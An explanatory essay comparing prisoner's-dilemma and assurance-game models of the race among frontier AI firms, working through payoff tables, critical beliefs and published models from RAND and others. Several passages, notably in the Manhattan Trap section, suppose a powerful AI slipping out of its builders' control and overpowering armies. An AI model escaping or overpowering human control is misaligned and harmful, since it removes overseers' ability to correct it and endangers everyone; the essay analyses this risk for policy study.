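# Is the race among frontier AI firms a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

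## The two games and why the difference matters

A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models, and Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are trying to catch up. A frontier firm is a company working at or near the highest level of capability.

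Several leaders of these firms have said that AI could do catastrophic harm and that they would slow down if their rivals did too, yet the race continues. It might be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, so a joint slowdown would collapse even though all of them would welcome it. Or it might be an assurance game, in which each firm would rather slow down with the rest and presses ahead only for fear of slowing down alone. The difference matters for policy because firms in an assurance game may be able to restrain themselves once they have grounds to trust one another, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma trust will not help much and a state may have to force them to slow down.

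Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a model for each explanation. A firm is in a prisoner's dilemma if it gains by racing whatever its rivals do, and in an assurance game, often called the stag hunt, if it races out of fear that they will.

### One table, two firms

In game theory, a game has players, the moves open to each player, and a payoff to each for every combination of moves. Here the players are two firms, A and B. Each can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or restrain, which means holding development to a pace that safety work can match. Neither firm sees the other's choice before making its own. A firm's payoff is a number for how good it considers the outcome, counting everything it cares about, such as revenue, staying in business, and the world's survival. Payoffs need not be selfish. The Stanford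 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that players who rationally pursue any goals can all achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrains | R, R | S, T |
| Firm A races | T, S | P, P |

In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The letters stand for the payoffs' traditional names. R is the reward for joint restraint, T is the temptation to race while the other holds back, P is the punishment when both race, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for holding back alone.

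Suppose T = 60, R = 50, P = 25 and S = 5. If A expects B to restrain, A gets 50 by restraining and 60 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 5 by restraining and 25 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, so it is A's dominant strategy, meaning its best move whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 25 each when both could have had 50. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this result, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Joint racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 50 to 60 by racing.

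If T falls to 45 and the other payoffs stay the same, a firm that expects its rival to show restraint does better to restrain itself (50 against 45), and a firm that expects its rival to race does better to race (25 against 5). Neither move is dominant any more. This is the assurance game, which has one equilibrium in which both firms restrain themselves and another in which both race.

The two games differ in only one payoff. For firms that prefer joint restraint to a joint race and least want to be left behind, the dispute is over whether T is greater than R. That depends on whether a firm would rather race ahead alone, with whatever danger its own haste brings, or go slowly along with the others.

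### Deadlock, chicken and what racing looks like from outside

Two more preference orderings matter, because firms might not prefer joint restraint to a race, or might not want to race if their rivals do. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) compares all four games to explain how states cooperate with no authority above them.

| Game | Order of payoffs | The story | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
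| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Two prisoners each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other; both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet | Both race |
| Assurance game | R is best, and P > S | Hunters can take a stag only together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone | Both restrain, or both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Two great powers both like an arms race better than arms control | Both race |
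| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve | One races, the other yields |

Oye thought analysts overlooked deadlock because it is dull. He advised them to check whether the parties to a conflict have any common interest before asking why they failed to achieve it. If the leaders of two AI firms thought the danger was slight and the market worth fighting over, the firms would be in deadlock. Trust and bargaining would not slow them, because they would have nothing to gain from a bargain.

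This makes it hard to tell which game the firms are playing just by watching them. Two firms would race as fast as they can in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock, and this is also one of the two outcomes expected in an assurance game. It can even happen in chicken, if each firm wrongly expects the other to give way. The evidence has to come instead from the size of the payoffs, what firms believe about each other, and what they do when circumstances change.

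Verbal descriptions do not settle which game is being played either. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,612 catalogued AI risks by the games that could plausibly describe them. The model found strategic interaction in 604 of the risks and matched each of these to an average of three of the six available games. The instructions allowed several matches per risk, so the average shows little about any one case. But the paper lists "capability races" under the prisoner's dilemma and "safe-practice adoption" under the stag hunt, and both can describe the same decision by a frontier firm about how fast to go.

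The two firms also need not rank the outcomes the same way. Suppose racing is dominant for A, while B has the preferences of an assurance game. If B knows this about A, it will race too, and both will get P.

### Rousseau's hunters and Sen's savers

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Some men set out to hunt a deer, each knowing that he must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed. When a hare comes within reach of one of them, he leaves to chase it. In Rousseau's account, which SparkNotes' *The Second Part* reproduces in English, the man leaves because early humans were "perfect strangers to foresight" and he cares little what his companions lose, not because he mistrusts them.

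Modern writers gave the hunter a different reason to choose the hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) has two hunters each choose between a hare, worth 3 whatever the other does, and a deer, worth 4 to each if both hunt it and nothing to a man who hunts it alone. A sensible hunter with foresight may still choose the hare because he doubts that his partner will hunt the deer.

The word "assurance" comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, asked how much a society should save and invest for the future, and Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, sets out the two games Sen used. Sen's "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does better by not contributing, whatever the rest do, though all would prefer that everybody contributed. In his "assurance problem", contributing is the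 best move only when everyone else contributes. That would be a strict condition for the AI race, which has more than two frontier firms, because a single holdout makes contributing a mistake for the others.

### How sure a firm has to be

In an assurance game a firm should restrain if it is sure enough that its rival will. The payoffs determine how sure that is. Let q be the probability, in firm A's estimation, that B restrains. On average restraining then brings A

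qR + (1 − q)S,

and racing brings

qT + (1 − q)P.

Restraining is at least as good when q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S), and solving for q gives

q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the critical belief, the minimum probability of the rival's restraint that makes restraining worthwhile. It depends on R − T, what a firm loses by racing when its rival restrains, and P − S, what it loses by restraining when its rival races. The larger P − S is, the more confident a firm must be in its rival's restraint before restraining is worthwhile.

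Suppose R = 50, T = 45, P = 25 and S = 5, payoffs that can arise when racing carries a serious risk of disaster for everyone. The critical belief is then 20 / (5 + 20), or 0.8, at which racing and restraining both have an expected payoff of 41. If A thinks B has a 70 per cent chance of restraining, A can expect 39 from racing and 36.5 from restraining. It can therefore be rational for a firm to race even if it prefers joint restraint and thinks its rival will probably restrain.

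Other assurance games require much less trust. FAO's *5.2 Co-ordinated contributions*, a text on shared resources from the United Nations' food agency, describes two fishermen who each decide whether to put out one boat or two. If both put out one, each gets 8. If both put out two, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the man with two boats gets 6 and the other gets 1. The critical belief is 1 / (2 + 1), or one third, so each man can have reason to keep to one boat even if he thinks the other will probably put out two.

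In an assurance game, the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order, even when players meet only once. Oye held that in theory only the order matters in that case, which is true of the prisoner's dilemma because one move is dominant. But the fishermen and the firms both rank the payoffs R > T > P > S, and their prospects for restraint are very different. So even if we established that AI firms are in an assurance game, we would still not know how much trust they need.

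### The better outcome and the safer choice

Both equilibria of an assurance game are stable, and both firms prefer the one with joint restraint, which game theorists call payoff-dominant. Rational firms won't necessarily choose it, though. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so gives each move even odds, does better to race whenever T + P > R + S, which is equivalent to the critical belief being above one half. Joint racing is then the risk-dominant equilibrium. With the firms' numbers, T + P is 70 and R + S is 55, so racing is the safer choice. With the fishermen's numbers, the sums are 8 and 9, so holding back is both the better outcome and the safer choice.

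John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed both ideas, at first considered the payoff-dominant equilibrium the rational choice in a stag hunt, but Harsanyi later came to favour risk dominance. Under a still more cautious rule, a player considers only the worst outcome of each move, and a firm following that rule in an assurance game with these payoffs always races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects that such caution suits games in which the opponent gains from one's losses, whereas a rival in a stag hunt may be happy to see the other do well.

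Two firms that both prefer joint restraint may still race, partly because each is unsure what the other believes about it. Firm A may know that firm B prefers joint restraint but still fear that B will race, because B is unsure of A. B can reason the same way about A. As the FAO text explains, the two can then end up in the worse equilibrium even though each knows what the other wants. A chief executive's sincere statement that the company would like everyone to slow down therefore removes only part of the doubt.

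Promises may remove less doubt than one would hope. With T at 45 and P at 25, a firm that intends to race still gains if its rival restrains, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that in a stag hunt of this kind an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do", a conjecture that *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested experimentally. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) had earlier found support for the argument in laboratory games. Talk moved people towards the better equilibrium, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile where each player would want the other to cooperate whatever they planned to do themselves.

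Cooperation is harder with more players. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt in which the problem of trust multiplies with each extra hunter. Suppose a firm has four rivals who decide independently, and the restraint of the others is wasted if even one of them races. To be 80 per cent sure that all four will hold back, the firm must be about 95 per cent sure of each. Some joint efforts need only a critical number of contributors, and in that case the firm would need much less confidence in each rival.

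### From the game to the remedy

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a firm does best by racing, whatever its rivals do. Opening every laboratory to inspection would change nothing, because a firm would race even against a rival it trusted. The usual conclusion is that somebody must compel the players. W. W. Norton's textbook *A Primer on Game Theory* uses the example of national defence, which everyone would like to enjoy while others pay. In that example, only a state with the authority to levy taxes solves the problem.

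In an assurance game, by contrast, information about rivals can determine what a player does. *Institutions and the Free Rider* proposes the assurance problem as an alternative to the one-off prisoner's dilemma because, when each person's best choice depends on what others will do, people have an incentive to build and maintain institutions that coordinate their expectations. For AI firms, such institutions might be published development plans or outside inspectors.

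People commonly infer that the race needs coercion if it is a prisoner's dilemma, but only transparency if it is an assurance game. Both parts of that inference need testing. Firms that face each other repeatedly may sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma without a state, and voluntary disclosure may not create enough confidence in an assurance game with a critical belief of 0.8. Coercion and transparency can also work together. Hammond remarks that anyone who cares about the general good should want to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem, and a fine on racing that lowered T from 60 to 45 would do this. The firms would still have to trust each other, or at least trust that the fine would be collected.

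The two games lead to different conduct when the firms move in turn and B can see whether A has restrained. In the assurance game, B gets 50 by restraining too and 45 by racing, so it follows, and A can safely go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 50 by restraining but 60 by racing, so it would race, and A, foreseeing this, doesn't restrain. AI firms would struggle to verify each other's restraint, since a company can announce a slower pace and speed up again in private, and its rivals may not find out for months.

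## The case that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In its strongest form, the argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma runs as follows.

1. Being the first to build a far more capable AI is worth a great deal to a firm, and racing makes a firm more likely to be first.
2. If haste causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on outsiders, so the firm counts only a small part of it.
3. With several firms at the frontier, one firm's restraint barely lowers the total danger.
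4. Racing therefore pays for each firm, whatever its rivals do.
5. Yet every firm would be better off if all of them restrained themselves.
6. So the firms will race until a state coerces them into slowing down.

Step 4 means that T > R and P > S, and step 5 means that R > P. Without step 5, the game would be Deadlock, and the firms would have no reason to regret the race.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

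Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

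Each team is tempted to reduce its safety slightly to improve its odds of winning. When all of them do so, nobody's odds improve and the danger grows. For example, suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and e and μ both equal 1. If both took full safety precautions, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But either could gain by taking fewer precautions, so they settle at a safety level of 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of only 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

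In general, teams in this state of ignorance settle at a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Extra teams therefore lower safety. Knowledge can lower it too. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
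| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner will probably be a strong team with no need to gamble. When enmity and μ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. The model covers what teams know about rivals' capability, not whether they know that rivals are holding back, so the result is a weak argument against inspecting firms to check for restraint.

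Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. That would fit a prisoner's dilemma, but companies in an assurance game would also cut corners if they expected their rivals to.

Later models changed the timing of the race and the consequences of a disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds. In each round, teams either follow or ignore safety precautions. A disaster becomes more likely the more often the winner ignored them, and only the teams that took risks lose their gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hits all teams equally in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because every team gets zero.

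Two models let firms stop as well as cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms choose their speed at every moment, and a disaster ends the profits of both. If the firms are level, they can both pause while AI is only a little more capable than safety research can handle, but they race once it is well beyond that. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, as in an assurance game. Modelling a race that firms can halt, instead of a single contest, has therefore weakened the case for a prisoner's dilemma.

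### RAND's two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a simpler model for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries, such as the United States and China, compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military value. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk.

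One country gets to AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If they go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse of AI, loss of control over it, and conflict between great powers. The expected payoffs are

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

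S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

A country therefore gains by accelerating against a restrained rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left-hand side is the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this product exceeds c, and an assurance game, which the paper calls a coordination game, if it is less than c.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, so the left-hand side is 24. If c is 15, the payoffs are T = 69, R = 60, P = 45 and S = 21, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, T falls to 54 while R stays at 60, and the game is an assurance game. Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues do not claim to have shown which game describes the real race, and they assign no values to A, B, x or c.

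In the repeated version, in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries meanwhile earn returns from lesser advances. Those returns can make it worthwhile again to race against a restrained rival. Suppose c = 30, p = 0.9, and each country must stick to one pace throughout. The countries then earn interim returns for nine rounds on average. If a lone racer earns just 1 more per round than it would under joint restraint, it gains 9 in all, which outweighs the 6 it loses by racing in the one-shot game.

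Countries have better prospects when they can respond to each other. Suppose both begin at the baseline pace, and both accelerate for good once either does. Suppose also that c is again 15, which makes the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, and that the only interim return is the extra 1 for racing alone. Keeping to the baseline is worth 60 to a country and breaking away about 48, because there is only a one-in-ten chance that AGI will arrive before the rival responds. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can notice the acceleration. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until countries can verify each other's pace and agree that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

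Root (2026) reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND. The United States and China would grow fastest economically if they cooperated, but in the one-shot game the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and new weapons that upset the balance of power, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only in the last version, where the dangers of AI itself build up over time. Repeated play helps cooperation in the other RAND model but worsens the rivalry in this one, so repetition alone does not ensure cooperation.

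### From countries to firms

Sabotage is the part of Root's model that applies least to firms. A firm that attacked a rival's data centres would be committing a crime, and a government could punish it, whereas countries have no such authority over them. For the same reason, coercion is a more practical remedy for a race between firms than for a race between states.

Much of the model by Abraham and colleagues applies to frontier firms, which also compete to be first. Interim returns are probably at least as important to these firms, since they sell one AI model while they build the next. But Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices, and the American firms' pace is not set that way. They also assume two players with equal payoffs and a shared view of the danger, whereas there are more than two frontier firms and their leaders may disagree about the risk.

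The biggest change is in c. A government has reason to count harm to its whole population, while a company can lose only what it owns. The people who run the company may care about more than that, however. Suppose the expected harm of a race to the whole world is 1,000 on the scale used above. A government that counts a tenth of this harm has a c of 100 and is in an assurance game, while a firm that counts 1.5 per cent has a c of 15 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other numbers stay the same, firms are more likely than countries to face a prisoner's dilemma.

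The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if firms count enough of the harm to want everyone to slow down, but too little to slow down when everyone else does. In the example, c has to lie between 0 and 24. If a firm counted none of the harm, c would be zero, and joint restraint would be worth no more to it than a joint race. If racing also brought in more revenue along the way, the firm would be in deadlock.

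### The premise that does the work

The dispute is about what a firm should do if all its rivals restrain themselves. In that situation, the firm's own haste is the main source of danger, and in the RAND model it is the only source, so the claim that one firm's restraint barely lowers the danger does not support the prisoner's dilemma case. That case therefore depends on whether the value of being first outweighs the harm that the firm counts as its own.

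An argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) seems to make this comparison unnecessary. Tan also models two countries. Suppose that AGI, if it works, is worth 100 to the first country to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and there is an even chance of a disaster in which each country loses 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is −460 and the follower's is −500, so leading is better by 40. It would still be better by 40 if each country lost a million in the disaster, because the follower suffers it too. The size of the disaster cancels out, and Tan concludes that it will not deter anyone.

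However, this assumes that the rival will deploy if the first country does not. Tan states this assumption openly, replying to Abraham and colleagues that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's covers a race already under way. If neither country deployed, each would get 0, which is far better than −460. With that outcome included, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, so the game is an assurance game. If both rush and each has an even chance of leading, the critical belief is only about 0.04. The cancellation can explain why a race continues once each side expects the other to deploy, but that can also happen in an assurance game.

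Tan adds that a developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has an extra reason to win the race, and that this reason is stronger the worse the disaster would be. Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It also no longer applies if the rivals would hold back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a better case for the prisoner's dilemma by deriving the temptation to race from a model of firms' incentives. In the model, three firms each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. One of them wins a commercial prize, and a firm improves its odds by arriving earlier. When they race, they use half their computing power for capability research, get through the dangerous period in 18 months, and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The common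 pace that would be best for the firms themselves takes 69 months and carries a 6 per cent risk. But if they all pledged to keep to that pace, each would gain by speeding up, so T > R.

This result depends on how strongly the prize rewards speed, which Gan did not measure. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then set the reward for speed at the level that would make firms race that fast, so the value of being first is inferred from the race it is supposed to explain. With half that reward, the firms spend 8 per cent of their computing power on capability research and the risk is 49 per cent. Gan presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

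Gan's figures also cast some doubt on the claim that one firm's restraint barely matters. If one firm alone adopts the slower common pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This drop of 18 percentage points is only 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule for all three firms would achieve, but it is not negligible.

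The main models treat the two quantities that matter most as follows:

| Model | Players | What being first is worth | Who suffers in a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams | Assumed, through the choice of e | All teams equally |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | Left open, as A − B | Both countries equally |
| Tan | Two countries | Assumed to be nearly everything | Both countries equally |
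| Gan | Three firms | Inferred from an assumed speed | All firms equally |

None of the four counts harm to outsiders separately. The claim that firms ignore most of the damage they might do therefore rests on the general point that losses are capped for a company but not for the public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the claim some support, since firms in that model can more easily sustain a slower pace if they count society's losses along with their own.

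The argument for the value of being first is thin. Abraham and colleagues point to influence over standards, access to new markets and military advantage, and cite estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. Those estimates are for the whole world, but the model depends on the difference in payoff between first and second place. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers may benefit from the leader's work, which would narrow that difference or even reverse it. Tan expects the winner to take almost everything because AGI would greatly speed up its progress in every field, from research to military power. So far Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all at the frontier, and none has shut out the others. One forecast is that a lead may come to matter far more as AI takes over AI research.

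If racing pays whatever rivals do, stopping it requires changing the payoffs, but that may not require coercion. In Gan's model, firms slow to the common pace if all of them publish their capability findings at once, because then nobody can get ahead. Tan suggests that developers share the winner's prize. But each firm would gain by keeping its best findings private, and a winner would gain by keeping the whole prize, so someone might still have to enforce either arrangement.

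## The case that the race is an assurance game

If a firm rushes to build a powerful AI and then loses control of it, the disaster ruins that firm along with everyone else. A firm that takes this danger seriously would rather see every frontier firm slow down than win a race it may not survive, so R is greater than T. It races anyway because slowing down alone would lose it the lead without removing the danger, so P is greater than S. The risk of shared ruin does not guarantee these preferences, since each firm in Gan's model would still gain by going faster than a common pace.

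Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gave an early version of the argument with made-up numbers. Building AI costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If AI is safe, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If building it is sure to destroy everything, nobody has a reason to build, whatever the others do. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses 10. A player can now expect 0 if neither builds, −1 from building alone, −6 if both build, and −10 from holding back alone. This is an assurance game with a critical belief of 0.8. Even with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a player does better by holding back only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back too.

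### The Manhattan Trap

The best-known statement of the case is about states rather than firms. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether the United States should start a crash programme, like the one that built the atomic bomb, to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They borrow two assumptions from its supporters. One is that the first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over all others. The other is that states are rational, well informed, and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should fear the race.

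A racing state would first have to avoid a war, because its rivals would see the programme as a threat to their existence and have reason to attack it. They might not attack if they didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The state couldn't hide the programme from them, because the data centres would be too large. The rivals might also hold back if they expected to win themselves, but that implies a close race with no time to spare for safety.

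If the state avoided war, it could still lose control of the AI it built. A system able to overpower the world's armies would be as dangerous to its maker as to anyone else. One state could get that far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, and the country might lose its democracy.

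Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for a joint race, and 2 and 0 when the two states choose differently. Their table gives the 2 to the state that restrains itself alone, which would make restraint the best move whatever the other state does. This contradicts their description, so the two numbers seem to have been swapped by mistake. If the lone racer gets the 2 instead, the critical belief is only one ninth, meaning that a state does better to restrain itself if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above one ninth.

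They infer that inspection of rivals could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, because the confidence a state needs (the critical belief) falls as the gap between the payoffs from joint restraint and joint racing widens. The relevant gap is instead the one between the payoffs from joint restraint (R) and racing alone (T). If T were 9 instead of 2, the critical belief would rise to one half, even though the gap between joint restraint and joint racing would be unchanged.

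In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar case against racing. They add that at most one side can win, and the winner may not be the side that started the race.

### How costly a disaster has to be

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger is great enough to make restraint attractive, but they don't calculate how great it has to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do so with a model of two states and four variables:

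- the capability gap, which is how far one side is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled AI, C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ.

In this model, each side either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and if it paused there is none. One side always wins eventually, so pausing means going slowly enough to be safe, which is also what restraint means for frontier firms.

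If its rival pauses, a side does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W / r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))L − 1,

where r is the 15 per cent risk and L is the side's chance of losing if both go at the same pace. For two equally capable sides in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1, the model gives these payoffs:

| C | T | R | P | S | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
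| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Assurance game | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Assurance game | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Restraint is always best | None |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game once C, the badness of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, reaches about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, each side restrains itself even if the other races. If the winner's prize, W, is reduced to 0.7, the game becomes an assurance game at a lower C, about 0.8.

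Doubling σ also lowers the threshold to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it controls how much extra speed improves a side's chance of winning. A higher σ makes the result depend more on luck, so each side gains less by hurrying.

An unequal race can go differently, for example when one side is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time if both go at the same pace. In that case, if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it would be neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

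They also argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the founding of public AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government puts C above the threshold, and they accept that the room for a moratorium seems limited at present. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favours restraint. If a pause removed only some of the risk, C would have to be higher.

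### From states to firms

Loss of control threatens a firm as much as a state, but the other dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* apply less to firms. Firms do not go to war, and the concentration of power that would endanger a democracy might appeal to the head of the firm that held it.

States in that argument also want only security, so they gain nothing by beating a rival that has stopped racing. Firms want to grow, so they may gain from it. Grace wrote in TIME that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. Katzke and Futerman's claim that R exceeds T is therefore easier to defend for states than for firms.

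The model by Roussel and colleagues carries over better to companies, because its formulas don't require the players to be states, but the size of C changes. If a company counted only the loss of its own business, C would be zero, and in a winner-takes-all market the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

But a company like that would be in an assurance game if W were below about 0.39, meaning second place is worth more than about 61 per cent of first. A firm therefore doesn't need to care about humanity to prefer joint restraint. It may be enough that the runner-up does well and that a disaster would put everyone out of business. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly finds that firms always race when the risk is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate, but that racing is not an equilibrium when it is high.

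*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Presumably they race because a rival's AGI would be no better for them than their own, in which case their motive is fear of the rival rather than the value of AGI.

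### Building a weapon and using it

People who think the AI race cannot be stopped often compare it to the nuclear arms race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2026, argues that they focus on the wrong part of nuclear history.

In the essay's example, building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma. Weapons cost 1, and a country that has them can take 2 from one that doesn't. A country therefore gets 1 if it arms alone, 0 if neither arms, −1 if both do, and −2 if only its rival does. Using the weapons, however, is an assurance game, provided that each side could still retaliate after an attack. A country gets 0 if neither attacks, −2 if it attacks alone and its rival retaliates, −4 if both attack, and −5 if only its rival attacks. Each side therefore prefers peace if it expects peace, and prefers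 to attack if it expects an attack.

The essay responds to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that a country can build a nuclear bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50 per cent. The essay accepts Ash's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. If building AI is like using a weapon, and the weapon may destroy whoever uses it, the race resembles the second nuclear game more than the first.

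Its model is simple. Suppose that winning is worth V, losing costs V, a disaster costs everyone D, and h is the chance that the builder loses control. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. The payoffs are then

T = (1 − h)V − hD

R = 0

P = −hD

S = −(1 − h)V − hD.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when h exceeds V / (V + D). If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50 per cent chance of disaster, as Ash supposed. It falls to 10 per cent if disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay argues that most leaders of Western frontier firms take the danger seriously enough to make the race an assurance game, noting that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more.

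However, an assurance game would be of little practical use if the chance of disaster were only 10 per cent. The critical belief in this model is (1 − h)V / hD, which equals 1 at that point, so a firm would have to be certain that its rival would hold back. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and D is still 9 times V, the critical belief falls to 0.44.

According to the essay, the fear of losing never turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because T and R do not depend on how bad losing is. But it affects how much trust a firm needs. At the same 20 per cent, the critical belief would be 0.62 if losing were three times as bad as winning is good, and 0.29 if losing were not bad at all.

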